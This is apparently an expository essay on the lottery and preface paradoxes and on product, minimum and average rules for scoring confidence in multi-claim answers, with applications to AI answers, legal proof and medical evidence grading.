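Makinson concluded that the author was "being rational even though inconsistent". He challenged consistency, the requirement that a person's beliefs could all be true together, while Kyburg challenged closure. In 2012, Makinson found that the two lessons support each other. Inconsistent beliefs also arise in a lottery with exact odds, so the vagueness of everyday talk can't fully explain them. The trouble with conjunction isn't a quirk of probability theory either, because it also occurs in a preface with no numbers in it.

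### What a threshold of 0.9 does to 20 claims

The Lockean thesis is a stronger version of Kyburg's step 2. It holds that one should believe a claim outright exactly when one's credence in it is above a threshold. Douven, in *Lotteries, Knowledge, and Rational Belief*, notes that this conflicts with closure and a ban on believing contradictions, although all three seem plausible. Raising the threshold only means that the paradox needs a larger lottery. With a threshold of 0.9, 11 tickets are enough, since each has a 10/11 chance of losing. With 0.99, it takes 101 tickets.

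If an answer makes 20 independent claims, each with a credence of 0.95, a reader whose threshold for belief is 0.9 believes every claim. The reader can also believe two claims together, which have a probability of 0.9025, but not three, which have a probability of 0.857, so closure already fails at three claims. The probability that all 20 are true is 0.36, and the probability that at least one is false is 0.64. Both are below the threshold, so the reader believes neither. The reader's beliefs are therefore consistent, and the full preface paradox arises only at 45 claims, when the probability of at least one error passes 0.9.

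How errors fall across answers changes the picture, as it did for the joint probability.

| Where the errors fall | Probability that all 20 are true | What the reader believes besides each claim |
|---|---|---|
| One in every answer | 0 | At least one claim is false |
| Independently | 0.36 | Nothing about the whole |
| Mostly in answers on unfamiliar topics | 0.74 | Nothing about the whole |
| All in the 5% of answers that are wrong throughout | 0.95 | All 20 claims are true |

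A 20-claim answer with exactly one error, equally likely to be in any claim, is like a 20-ticket lottery with one winner. Each claim is 95% likely to be true, but they can't all be true. The preface paradox arises at 45 claims if errors are independent, and at 219 if they cluster on unfamiliar topics. It never arises if errors occur only in answers that are wrong throughout, however many claims an answer makes.

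The philosophers James Hawthorne and Luc Bovens ran this kind of calculation backwards in a 1999 article in *Mind*, using the paradoxes to work out a person's threshold from what the person believes. Someone who believes that a given ticket will lose in a fair lottery of 100, but not in one of 50, has a threshold between 0.98 and 0.99. Prefaces also give a limit. Suppose an author with coherent credences, meaning ones that obey the axioms of probability, believes each of n claims and believes that at least one is false. If the threshold is t, the doubt about each claim is at most 1 − t, so the probability of an error is at most n(1 − t). But the author believes that there is an error, so this probability must also be at least t. Therefore t ≤ n(1 − t), which gives

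t ≤ n / (n + 1).

If an author asserts 20 claims without qualification, and also asserts without qualification that one of them is wrong, the author's confidence threshold for belief can be no higher than 20/21, about 0.952. An author with a higher threshold has asserted something that doesn't meet it, either in the body of the text or in the preface.

### Why a book is not a lottery

In a lottery, each losing ticket makes the others more likely to win. With 20 tickets, the probability that ticket 2 loses falls from 0.95 to 18/19, or 0.947, once ticket 1 has lost. The probability of losing keeps falling for the remaining tickets as more lose, until the last one is certain to win. A book's claims, by contrast, can all be true. If they are independent, the twentieth claim still has a probability of 0.95 when the other 19 are true, and if they share a source or a topic, its probability will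 usually be higher.

The philosopher John Pollock thought that this difference called for different verdicts. *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994) treats reasoning as a network of arguments, some of which defeat others. If one friend says it is raining and an equally reliable friend says it is sunny, each report defeats the other, and a sensible person believes neither. Pollock called this collective defeat and argued that it also occurs in the lottery. Since one ticket must win, the reasons for thinking that all the tickets but one will lose are also reasons for thinking that the remaining ticket will win. This is true of every ticket, so nobody should believe that any particular ticket will lose, only that it very probably will.

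He supported this with an example of a bet. Suppose a one-dollar ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning a billion dollars. It is worth about a thousand dollars, so a rational person buys it. But someone entitled to believe outright that the ticket will lose should refuse it at any price, so nobody can be entitled to that belief. The problem is that this argument also rules out many other beliefs. At long enough odds, it would be rational to bet that the Sydney Harbour Bridge did not open in 1932, yet most people would still say they believe it did.

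The preface paradox differs from the lottery paradox in why we expect an exception. A lottery has a winner however many other tickets have lost, whereas an author expects an error because a book has so many chances to contain one. If the book contains an error and 19 of its 20 claims are true, the remaining claim must be false, so the case for any 19 seems to count against the twentieth, as it would in a lottery. But supposing that 19 claims are true also cuts the probability of an error from 0.64 to 0.05, which leaves too little reason to doubt the twentieth. Pollock's reasoning program, OSCAR, includes an algorithm that distinguishes the two structures.

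Most long AI answers resemble the book in the preface paradox, but some resemble the lottery. A model might list 20 possible causes of an engine fault and label each one unlikely. If one of the 20 must be the cause, each label can be well supported even though the answer as a whole rules out every possible cause, including the real one.

### Giving up closure

Kyburg's solution has more support than its early reputation suggests. In *Preface Writers Are Consistent*, Clarke recounts a game by the philosopher Richard Foley, who, like Kyburg, allows rational people to hold inconsistent beliefs. Nine of ten cups cover a pea. A player guesses whether each cup covers one, winning a dollar for a right guess and losing a dollar for a wrong one. The best policy is to guess "pea" every time, which earns exactly eight dollars even though one guess is certain to be wrong. A player who tries for a perfect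 score by guessing "no pea" for one cup has a 10% chance of ten dollars and a 90% chance of six, which averages $6.40.

The same reasoning can justify a threshold. Suppose a true belief earns one point and a false one loses nine. Believing a claim with credence p then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 0.9. Twenty claims at 0.95 earn an expected ten points. Adding the belief that all 20 are true would lose an expected 5.4 points if the claims are independent, so someone who cares about accuracy should leave it out. At 45 claims, the belief that at least one is false has a small positive expected value, so the believer should add it, even though this makes the whole set inconsistent.

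The philosophers Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson (2015) developed this idea into a replacement for the consistency requirement. On their view, a set of beliefs is faulty if some alternative set is at least as accurate in every possible situation and more accurate in at least one. The ten guesses of "pea" pass this test because any other set of guesses does worse in some arrangement of the cups. The beliefs of a careful preface writer also pass. Any set passes if a single assignment of probabilities makes every belief in it more likely than not.

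This answers the complaint that inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, but Clarke thinks there is a deeper reason to want consistency. A valid argument is supposed to give anyone who accepts its premises a reason to accept its conclusion. If a rational author may believe every premise and deny the conclusion, it is unclear why other valid arguments should persuade anyone. David Christensen, in his book *Putting Logic in Its Place* (2004), holds that logic constrains credences and places no separate constraint on outright beliefs. The rule for adding doubts shows how this can work, because someone who is confident in each premise of a valid argument must also be fairly confident in its conclusion if the premises are few, but not necessarily if there are many.

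Makinson takes a similar view and keeps conjunction as a "lossy" rule, which a reasoner may use as long as they track how much probability each use loses. Without that tracking, the logic of threshold beliefs allows a reasoner to conjoin an accepted claim with a second one only if the evidence makes the second one certain.

Makinson also describes a "quick and dirty" practice in which a reasoner accepts whatever passes a threshold and from then on treats it as certain. Some computer scientists like it because it needs little bookkeeping. A program does the same thing if it keeps the claims in an AI answer that have a probability above 0.9 and passes them to another program as facts. If the second program relies on three of these claims together, the probability that all three are true may be below the 0.9 threshold. Makinson considers it foolhardy to discard the probabilities when they are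 available.

### Keeping closure by adding exceptions

Many philosophers want to keep closure because people expect to be able to combine two conclusions they have drawn from the evidence to reach a third. The popular solution is to accept highly probable claims unless some further condition, called a defeater, applies. Its supporters hope to find a defeater that rules out the claim that a given lottery ticket will lose, but still allows nearly all other highly probable claims.

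*Generalizing the Lottery Paradox* (Douven and Williamson, 2006) shows that one of Pollock's proposed repairs ends up accepting only claims with a probability of 1. The proposal excludes any claim that belongs to a minimally inconsistent set of highly probable claims, which is a contradictory set that would become consistent if it lost any member. Take the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, with a credence of 0.95, and a fair lottery with 20 tickets. For each ticket, form the statement "either the bridge did not open in 1932 or this ticket will lose". Each statement has a probability of at least 0.95, because each ticket has a 0.95 chance of losing. But if the bridge did open in 1932, the 20 statements together imply that every ticket loses, and one ticket must win. The claim about the bridge therefore belongs to such a set, and the proposal excludes it. The same construction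 works for any claim with a probability below 1.

The odd statements look like cheating, and one could try to ban them by requiring that any two members of the set count against each other, as lottery tickets do. This amendment fails in the preface case. Among 45 independent claims, each with probability 0.95, no claim counts against any other, so the amended rule allows us to accept them all. It also allows us to accept that at least one is false, which has probability 0.9006, and closure then leads to a contradiction.

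Douven and Williamson go on to prove that when there are finitely many equally probable possibilities, any formal rule that respects closure and accepts one uncertain claim must accept a contradiction. A rule is formal if it depends only on probabilities and logical relations. Suppose such a rule accepts that a fair 20-sided die will not land on 20, which has a probability of 0.95. Relabelling the faces changes neither the probabilities nor the logical relations, so the rule must also accept "not 19", "not 18" and so on down to "not 1". By closure, it must then accept that the die will land on no face.

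A later reply, *The Lottery Paradox Generalized?*, disputes that this second result generalises the first or has the force that Douven and Williamson give it. The reply treats the result as a precise description of which claims are lottery claims when all tickets have equal chances. The equal-chances condition matters because, in most real questions, some possibilities are far more likely than others, and a formal rule could use those differences.

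### Belief as stably high credence

Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher at Munich, has proposed such a rule. Staffel (2015), in *Beliefs, buses and lotteries*, sets out his stability theory, which keeps closure, consistency and a modified Lockean thesis together. A proposition A is stable if its probability stays above one half whatever one learns that is consistent with it:

P(A | B) > 1/2 for every B that is consistent with A and has a probability above zero.

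A rational person's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others, has to be stable, and its probability sets the threshold for belief. Closure then holds because the person also believes whatever follows from that strongest belief.

When there are only a few possibilities, it is easy to find the stable propositions by ranking the possibilities from most to least probable. A group from the top of the list is stable if its least probable member is more probable than everything outside the group combined. In Staffel's example the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.11, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01. The top possibility fails because 0.5 does not exceed the 0.5 left over. The top two pass because 0.3 exceeds 0.2, so with a threshold of 0.8 a person may believe that one of these two is true. The top three also pass, with a threshold of 0.91. In Leitgeb's earlier version the strongest stable proposition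 fixed the threshold, but he later let the choice depend on the person's stakes, interests and focus of attention.

The theory handles the lottery well. If each of 20 tickets is a separate possibility, no group smaller than the full 20 is stable, so nobody may believe that a given ticket will lose. A long answer is harder, because 20 claims have 2²⁰ (about a million) possible patterns of true and false. If the claims are independent and each has a probability of 0.95, the pattern in which all are true has a probability of 0.36, less than the 0.64 left over. Adding the patterns with one error doesn't help, because each has a probability of about 0.019, less than the 0.26 total for patterns with two or more errors. Adding further patterns in order of probability also fails until the only one left out is the pattern in which all 20 claims are false. The only stable proposition with a probability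 below 1 is therefore that at least one of the claims is true, and a reader who follows the theory may not believe any particular one.

With 13 claims, however, the probability that all are true is 0.51, so the reader may believe all 13 if a threshold that low is acceptable. Adding a fourteenth claim that is equally well supported means the reader can no longer believe any of them. It is hard to see why a sensible reader should behave like this.

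Leitgeb can reply that nobody surveys a million patterns. A reader who asks only whether the seventh claim is true considers two possibilities, with credences of 0.95 and 0.05, and may believe the claim. A reader who asks only whether the answer contains an error also considers two, with credences of 0.64 and 0.36, and may believe that it does if the context permits a threshold of 0.64. The underlying credences are the same in both cases, but the beliefs depend on how the reader divides the possibilities. Staffel describes the same effect in the lottery, where a person who considers one ticket against all the rest may believe that it will lose. She grants that dividing a lottery ticket by ticket is more natural. A long answer has no equally natural division, since even the number of claims depends on who splits it. For prefaces, Leitgeb has suggested that the author believes the weaker claim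 that most of the book is true, which is closer to what the average rule measures.

Staffel's main objection to the stability theory concerns the kind of evidence behind a credence. Suppose a bus hits a parked car at night, and the owner has a credence of 0.9 that the bus was blue. In one version, the reason is that 90% of the buses in the area are blue. In the other, half are blue, and a witness who is 90% reliable reports that the bus was blue. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that only the witness's report justifies an outright belief, and courts tend to agree. If so, no rule based on credences alone can fully explain when belief is justified. Staffel concludes that the stability theory must either give up describing ordinary belief or add conditions that would make stability redundant.

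A calibrated credence for a claim in an AI answer is a statistic about claims with similar scores, much like the share of blue buses. A cited passage that states the claim is more like a witness. So two claims with the same credence may differ in whether a reader should simply believe them.

Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, studies how beliefs formed by Leitgeb's rule change when new evidence arrives. Godo, Pino Pérez and colleagues examine how the rule relates to the logical consequences of beliefs above a threshold. Neither removes the rule's dependence on how one divides the possibilities.

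### Are preface writers inconsistent at all?

Clarke denies that the author in Makinson's story holds inconsistent beliefs. He imagines a historian, Jennifer, giving a lecture on her book. A questioner argues that because she stands by each of her many claims, she must think she has made no mistakes, which is arrogant. Most people find this unfair. Jennifer can reply that she never claimed to be free of error, is sure she has made a mistake somewhere and retracts nothing. Clarke argues that if her beliefs were plainly contradictory, the questioner would have a point and her reply would sound much worse.

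Others had already tried to remove the contradiction by noting that the preface is about the author's beliefs, while the book is about history. Clarke thinks this is not enough, because an author who knows which claims are in the book and what it is for a belief to be false can get from "one of my claims is false" to the denial of the conjunction of those claims in two easy steps.

His own explanation is that belief depends on context. To believe something is to rule out the alternatives one is taking seriously at the time. While writing about the fifteenth century, Jennifer takes seriously other ways that history might have gone, and rules them out. She considers her own general fallibility only when she writes the preface, and there she no longer believes the individual claims outright, only that each is very likely. She never holds all the contradictory beliefs in a single context, which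 is all that respect for valid arguments requires, because people consider an argument's premises and conclusion together.

An obvious objection is that a perfectly rational Jennifer would consider everything at once. Clarke answers that she should then drop the outright beliefs. In his example, one expert predicts that basketball team A will not win a game and another predicts that team B will not, and draws almost never happen. Nobody should believe both predictions and also believe that one is wrong. It is sensible to think only that each prediction is what one expert's evidence suggests. But this example is a two-ticket lottery, where each prediction is evidence against the other. Clarke needs more argument to extend his answer to a whole book, whose claims aren't evidence against one another. Someone who reads a list of 45 well-checked dates, with its error rate printed at the top, doesn't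 obviously have to stop believing the first date.

### Twenty flat claims and a warning

An AI answer that states 20 claims flatly and adds that some may be wrong is like a book whose preface admits there may be errors. Taken literally, the warning is consistent with the claims, because it means only that the probability of all 20 being true is below 1. "At least one of these is probably wrong" is a stronger warning. If each claim has a probability of 0.95, this warning is correct when errors are independent, since the chance of at least one error is then 0.64, but incorrect when errors cluster on unfamiliar topics and the chance is 0.26. "At least one of these is wrong" is stronger still. If stating it requires a probability of at least 0.9, 20 independent claims don't justify it but 45 do. Choosing among the three warnings requires an estimate of the joint probability, because any of them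 could be right given only the credences in single claims.

Clarke's account also works less well for a chatbot's answer than for a book. A historian writes the preface and the chapters in different frames of mind, and readers see them on different pages. Clarke notes that authors rarely attach such disclaimers to anything as short as a journal article. When a chatbot's warning appears directly under its claims, the reader considers both at once, and on Clarke's view should then add "probably" to every flat statement. On Kyburg's view, the reader can keep believing each claim and must only be careful about combining them. Both views lead to much the same behavior, since on either one the reader can use a single date from the answer but shouldn't rely on a conclusion that needs all 20.

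### Whether language models believe anything

All of this treats the source of the claims as having beliefs, or at least credences, but people dispute whether language models have either. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that a bare model predicts likely continuations of text and has no beliefs in the full sense, because it cannot check what it writes against the world and revise it. That argument is weaker against current systems, which search the web, run programs and correct themselves, though it is unclear whether the beliefs would belong to the model or to the larger system around it.

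In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested methods that try to infer from a model's internal activity whether it treats a sentence as true. The methods failed in basic ways, for example on sentences that differed from the training examples only by a "not". Levinstein and Herrmann still rejected the arguments that models cannot have beliefs, and held that experiments should settle the question. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street reached a similar position on credences in *On the Attribution of Confidence to Large Language Models* (2024). They find it plausible that models have credences but think the evidence is inconclusive, and they warn that the usual ways of measuring credences may not track them even if they exist.

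Stated confidence, token probabilities and agreement between repeated answers can give three different numbers for one claim, and none of them is guaranteed to be the model's credence. Rewording the request for confidence can also move an answer across a cut-off, as it did in the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues. If belief is a credence above a threshold, then either the rewording changed whether the model believed those answers, or the numbers measured something other than credence.

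The paradoxes apply whether or not an AI has beliefs. Kyburg's argument is about rules for accepting claims, and a spam filter or a fact-checking program can follow such a rule without believing anything. Any system that accepts individual claims above a fixed cut-off, and then lets a user combine them freely, will eventually allow a conclusion that falls below the cut-off.

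## The minimum rule and the weakest claim

The minimum rule gives a whole answer the credence of its least certain claim. This avoids the conflict behind the lottery and preface paradoxes, because if each of 20 claims has a credence above 0.9, the lowest credence is also above 0.9. Except in special cases, however, the lowest credence is not the probability that the whole answer is true. Several philosophers and computer scientists reply that support for a claim doesn't have to be a probability, and that the minimum is the right rule for the kinds of support they describe.

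### When the minimum equals the joint probability

Call the least certain claim W and its credence p. The chain rule works in any order, so it can start with W:

P(all true) = p × P(the other claims are all true | W is true)

This equals p only if the second factor is 1, meaning that if W is true, the other claims must be too. That happens when the least certain claim implies the others, as the claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in March 1932 implies that it opened in 1932. It also happens when the claims are either all true or all false, as when a model copies 20 figures from a single table that may be the wrong one.

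In all other cases the minimum is too high, because it is the upper Fréchet bound, the highest joint probability that the credences allow. By the lower Fréchet bound, the joint probability is at least the minimum minus the sum of the doubts about the other claims, so the minimum is nearly right when almost all the doubt is about one claim.

| Answer | Minimum | Joint probability if independent | Expected errors |
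|---|---|---|---|
| One claim at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.1 |
| One claim at 0.9 and 19 at 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Twenty claims at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 2 |

A model could keep adding claims at 0.9 without changing the minimum, even though each one adds 0.1 to the expected number of errors. Repeating a claim doesn't change the minimum either, whereas the product counts the same doubt twice if a program lists a fact twice when it splits an answer into claims. The minimum still depends on how the program divides the text. "Born in Warsaw in 1867" might have a credence of 0.90 as a single claim. If the program splits it into two claims, the place might have 0.97 and the year 0.93, which raises the minimum to 0.93.

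### Ranks and degrees of necessity

Wolfgang Spohn, a German philosopher, developed ranking theory in the 1980s as an account of belief that keeps closure under conjunction. Each claim has a rank κ, a whole number or infinity that measures how firmly a person disbelieves it. A claim with rank 0 is not disbelieved at all, and a contradiction has rank infinity. A person disbelieves "A or B" only as firmly as the less disbelieved of the two:

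κ(A or B) = min(κ(A), κ(B))

The strength of belief in A, written β(A), is the rank of its negation. "A and B" is false if either part is false, so

β(A and B) = κ(not A or not B) = min(β(A), β(B)).

Suppose an answer about a composer names her birthplace, her teacher and the year of her first symphony, and a reader believes these claims with strengths 5, 3 and 1. The reader then believes all three together with strength 1, the lowest of the three. In ranking theory, a person believes any claim with a strength above 0. Since the lowest of several positive numbers is positive, a person who believes each claim also believes all of them together, even if the answer adds 100 more claims with strength 1.

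Ranks behave like orders of magnitude of probability. If strength 1 means a doubt of one in a thousand and strength 2 a doubt of one in a million, the two doubts add up to 0.001001, which is almost the same as the larger doubt alone. This is why only the weakest claim counts. The approximation works for a few claims with tiny doubts, but a thousand claims with strength 1 could have a total doubt of 1. In a typical AI answer, where claims have doubts of 0.05 or 0.1, it fails with far fewer claims.

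Didier Dubois and Henri Prade, two French computer scientists, get the same rule from possibility theory. The possibility of a claim, Π, runs from 0 for what is impossible to 1 for what is fully consistent with current knowledge. The possibility of "A or B" is the higher of the two possibilities. The necessity of a claim, N, measures how far current knowledge excludes its negation:

N(A) = 1 − Π(not A)

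N(A and B) = 1 − max(Π(not A), Π(not B)) = min(N(A), N(B))

If the possibility that the composer had a different teacher is 0.3, and the possibility that she was born elsewhere is 0.1, the claims about her teacher and birthplace have necessities of 0.7 and 0.9. Together they have a necessity of 0.7, the lower of the two. A program that accepts every claim with a necessity above a fixed cut-off can therefore combine any accepted claims, and the result will also be above the cut-off.

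A necessity of 0.7 does not mean that claims with that necessity are true 70% of the time. When nothing is known about a question, a claim and its negation both have a possibility of 1 and so a necessity of 0, whereas their probabilities would have to add up to 1.

### Arguments and their weakest links

*Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (Pollock, 2001) defends a weakest-link principle, under which a deductive argument's conclusion is only as justified as its least justified premise. Some arguments also rely on reasons that later evidence could defeat, such as the fact that something looks red. These arguments are only as strong as the weakest of their premises and those reasons.

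He objects to multiplying probabilities because 100 independent premises at 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.37. If justification worked like probability, nobody could justifiably draw a conclusion that needed all 100. Yet an engineer readily calculates the size of a bridge girder from 100 independent measurements.

The engineer example is weaker than it seems. Engineers add safety margins, so they rely on the girder being strong enough, and a few small measurement errors won't make that false. The safer conclusion in Adams and Levine's telephone survey, that at least 600 people are Democrats, tolerates errors in the same way. If the girder would fail unless all 100 measurements were right, the engineer should hesitate.

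Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, adds a computational argument for the minimum rule. A reasoner has to work out degrees of justification quickly in the background while it draws further conclusions. To multiply them, it would first have to find out which claims are independent. Joining "P and Q" to "Q and P" obviously shouldn't lower anyone's confidence, but many equivalences are harder to spot, and in first-order logic no algorithm can settle every case. The minimum avoids this difficulty because repeated claims don't change it. But the rule's convenience doesn't make it accurate, and a program that checks a finished answer has more time than a reasoner that is still drawing conclusions.

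When a conclusion has several separate supports, Pollock gives it the strength of the strongest one. The volcano's date, with three supports at 0.8 each, would get 0.8 instead of 0.992. He accepts that two witnesses are usually better than one, but says this is only because experience shows that people who agree are usually right. In a community whose members confirmed one another's statements only when lying, a second witness would make a story less believable. This is a good reason not to assume that supports are independent.

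### Normic support

Martin Smith, a philosopher at Edinburgh, has a different reason for using the minimum. He says that evidence gives a claim "normic support" if the claim turning out false despite that evidence would need a special explanation. If a wall looks red but isn't, there must be an explanation, such as hidden red lights. If a lottery ticket wins, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to win. On this view, a person may justifiably believe that the wall is red but not that the ticket will lose, however unlikely it is to win.

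In *The Logic of Epistemic Justification*, Smith imagines three reliable friends who have each promised to come to a party. Each is 95% likely to come, independently of the others. With a threshold of 0.9, closure fails here just as it does for three claims in an answer. On the normic view, the host may still believe that all three will come, because any absence would need an explanation, such as illness or car trouble.

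The formal version of the theory arranges the situations that fit the evidence in layers, from the most normal outwards. A claim's degree of support is the number of layers, counting from the centre, before the first layer where it fails in some situation. If three claims first fail in the second, third and fourth layers, they have degrees 1, 2 and 3. Their conjunction fails wherever any of them does, so it first fails in the second layer and has degree 1, the same as the weakest claim. Smith calls this the Minimum Conjunct Rule in *The Hardest Paradox for Closure* and notes that it matches one of Spohn's axioms.

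With 100 friends, the rule still allows the host to believe that all of them will come, although the probability of this is about 0.6%. A host who ordered 100 meals on that basis would nearly always have food left over.

### The price of closure

Jaakko Hirvelä and Niall Paterson object that risks should add up. A bet that loses on a five or a six is surely riskier than one that loses only on a six. But a five and a six are equally normal results for a fair die, so the two bets have the same normic risk. Smith replies in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) that probabilities add up, but probability is only one legitimate way to think about risk.

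He points to how people use checklists. Before a long drive, someone checks the petrol, the oil and the tyres, finds a low risk of trouble with each, and concludes that the risk of anything going wrong is low. Adding up the probabilities would lead to much the same conclusion for a short list of very small risks, but might not for a long one. Normic risk also doesn't measure how often such journeys end in a breakdown.

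This is also why none of these measures can be calibrated in the usual sense, with each grade of support matched to a frequency of truth. Suppose checks show that 95% of single claims with grade 2 are true. Under the minimum rule, an answer made up of 20 such claims also has grade 2, but if the claims are independent, only 36% of such answers are entirely true. No single frequency fits both the claim and the answer. Spohn, Pollock and Smith can reply that their grades describe how well the evidence supports a belief. That may be so, but an editor deciding whether to print an answer unchecked needs to know how often such answers contain mistakes.

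### The conjunction problem in court

Legal scholars have argued about this choice since 1977, when the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published *The Probable and the Provable*. In a civil case the plaintiff usually has to prove several things, each on the balance of probabilities, which many people read as a probability above 0.5. Suppose the plaintiff must prove both that a driver was careless and that a faulty barrier made the injury worse, and the evidence gives each claim a probability of 0.7. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.49, so the plaintiff has proved each one but not the two together. Yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains, common-law courts arguably treat a case as proved once each part is.

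Cohen concluded that courts use a different kind of probability, which he called inductive. A claim's grade depends on the relevant tests it has survived. If the claim about the driver has survived four kinds of challenge and the claim about the barrier three, the two claims together have the lower grade. A case whose parts all reach the required grade therefore reaches it as a whole. The grades can be ranked but not multiplied. Weak evidence for a claim also doesn't count as strong evidence against it. For example, a rumour that the defendant spent the night in a bar does little to show that he was somewhere else.

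The statistician Philip Dawid replied in 1987 that ordinary probability works here if one measures how much the evidence supports a claim rather than the claim's final probability. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. It is also the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds. If both claims started at 0.5, the evidence raised the odds of each from 1 to 0.7/0.3, so the ratio is 2.3. The pair's probability rose from 0.25 to 0.49, which gives a ratio of 2.9. By this measure, the evidence supports the pair more strongly than it supports either claim.

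Rafal Urbaniak showed in 2019 that this does not always hold. If strong evidence raises one claim from 0.5 to 0.9 and weak evidence raises the other from 0.5 to 0.55, the ratio for the first claim is 9, but the ratio for the pair is again about 2.9. The probability of the pair also remains 0.49 under Dawid's reply, so a court that found for the plaintiff in many such cases would be wrong slightly more often than right.

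Edward Cheng proposed in 2012 that courts compare the plaintiff's account with each rival account separately. In the example, "both" has a probability of 0.49, "only the driver" and "only the barrier" have 0.21 each, and "neither" has 0.09, so the plaintiff wins. Urbaniak objects that the defendant need not choose among the last three and can answer "not both", which has a probability of 0.51.

Others think the court should judge the whole story against all the evidence, without first giving each part its own probability. This allows for dependence between the claims. If the same witness supports both, accepting the first might raise the probability of the second from 0.7 to 0.9, and the pair would have a probability of 0.63. *Varieties of Legal Probabilism* (Stefaniak and Urbaniak, 2018) lists the problem among those to solve before building a general probabilistic model of legal proof,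 and *Plausibility and probability in juridical proof* (Di Bello, 2019) interprets the legal standards in a way meant to avoid it.

Cohen's rule may well describe how courts reason, but it could produce many wrong verdicts when a case has many elements. With ten independent elements at 0.7 each, the minimum is still 0.7, but the probability that all ten are true is about 0.028. A court that found for the plaintiff in every such case would be wrong in about 97% of them.

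### Rating medical evidence by its weakest critical outcome

Medicine routinely uses a version of the minimum rule. The World Health Organization and many other bodies write guidelines using GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence about each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. The overall rating is normally the lowest rating among the outcomes critical to the decision. If the evidence that a drug prevents strokes has high certainty but the evidence about serious bleeding has low certainty, and both outcomes are critical, the overall rating is low.

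These ratings are ordered labels, so a panel can't multiply them. Like any minimum, the rule ignores how many outcomes there are, so a treatment with five critical outcomes of moderate certainty gets the same rating as a treatment with one. But the panel first decides which outcomes are critical, so poor evidence about a minor side effect doesn't lower the overall rating. Deciding first which claims are critical would also help with AI answers, where a plain minimum lets one doubtful aside determine the score of an otherwise solid text.

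### Which claim to check first

The weakest claim is usually the best one to check. If the claims are independent, confirming one with credence p multiplies the probability that all of them are true by 1/p, so confirming the claim with the lowest credence gives the largest gain. In an answer with one claim at 0.6 and 19 at 0.99, confirming the weak claim raises that probability from 0.50 to 0.83. With 20 claims at 0.95, confirming any one raises it only from 0.36 to 0.38. Stakes can change which claim to check first, since an error in a drug dose may matter more than an error in a middle name, even if the dose is more likely to be right.

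In an example of Smith's, a party guest tells an eminent primatologist three claims about primates, one from an encyclopaedia, one from a newspaper and one from a conversation. The primatologist says that something in this is wrong and is then called away, so the guest knows there is a mistake but not where it is. Smith argues that the guest may drop the claim from the conversation and go on believing the other two. His theory lowers the support for all three by the same amount, and only the weakest claim's support falls to zero.

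Probabilities give a more cautious result. Suppose the claims are independent and started with credences of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90. After the primatologist's remark, the claim from the conversation has a 62% chance of being false, so it is the right one to look up first. But the credence in the newspaper's claim has also fallen, from 0.95 to 0.69. In a longer answer, the weakest claim may be unlikely to be false even after we learn that the answer contains an error. If one claim started at 0.90 and 19 others at 0.95, the chance that the weakest claim is false is only 15%.

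The lowest credence is the one most likely to be an underestimate. Suppose 20 claims should each have a credence of 0.95, and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.91 on average, compared with 0.93 for the lowest of five. Longer answers therefore tend to get lower minimum scores even when their claims are equally reliable, and a claim may look weakest only because its estimate was too low.

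If the credences are sound, the minimum caps any reported probability that the whole answer is true. It does not cap the expected share of true claims, or the credence in a conclusion that doesn't need the weakest claim. For example, if an answer has one claim at 0.4 and 19 at 0.98, the average of 0.95 is a fair estimate of the share of claims that are true, but the probability that the whole answer is true is at most 0.4.

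## The average rule and the expected share of true claims

The average rule suits a reader who can tolerate a few mistakes and mainly wants to know how much of an answer is true. The mean credence across the claims equals the expected share of them that are true. Unlike the product rule, the average rule does not require the claims to be independent.

### Why dependence makes no difference

Let Xᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. If the credence in the claim is pᵢ, the expected value of Xᵢ is pᵢ × 1 + (1 − pᵢ) × 0 = pᵢ. The share of n claims that are true is (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n. The expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, a rule known as linearity of expectation, so

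E[share true] = (E[X₁] + … + E[Xₙ]) / n = (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n.

The expected number of true claims is the sum of their credences, regardless of how the errors are related. Suppose two claims have credences of 0.90 and 0.85. If both are true with probability 0.80, only the first with 0.10, only the second with 0.05, and neither with 0.05, the expected number of true claims is 2 × 0.80 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 1.75. If the two errors never occur together, the four probabilities become 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 and 0, and the expected number is still 2 × 0.75 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1.75.

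The expected number of errors is the sum of the doubts about each claim, where doubt is one minus credence. An editor with 1,000 answers of 20 claims each, and a calibrated credence of 0.95 in every claim, should expect about 1,000 errors. If every error costs the same to correct, the editor can budget for corrections without knowing how the errors are spread across the answers.

### The same mean with different numbers of errors

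Clustering matters when the harm from errors depends on how many fall in the same answer. The table gives the chances for a 20-claim answer with a credence of 0.95 in each claim. The third row is for the model with a 0.99 chance of being right on each claim in 90% of topics and a 0.59 chance in the rest.

| How errors occur | No error | One or two | Three or more | Five or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
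| One in every answer | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Independently | 35.8% | 56.6% | 7.5% | 0.3% |
| Mostly on unfamiliar topics | 73.6% | 16.3% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Only in answers that are wrong throughout | 95% | 0% | 5% | 5% |

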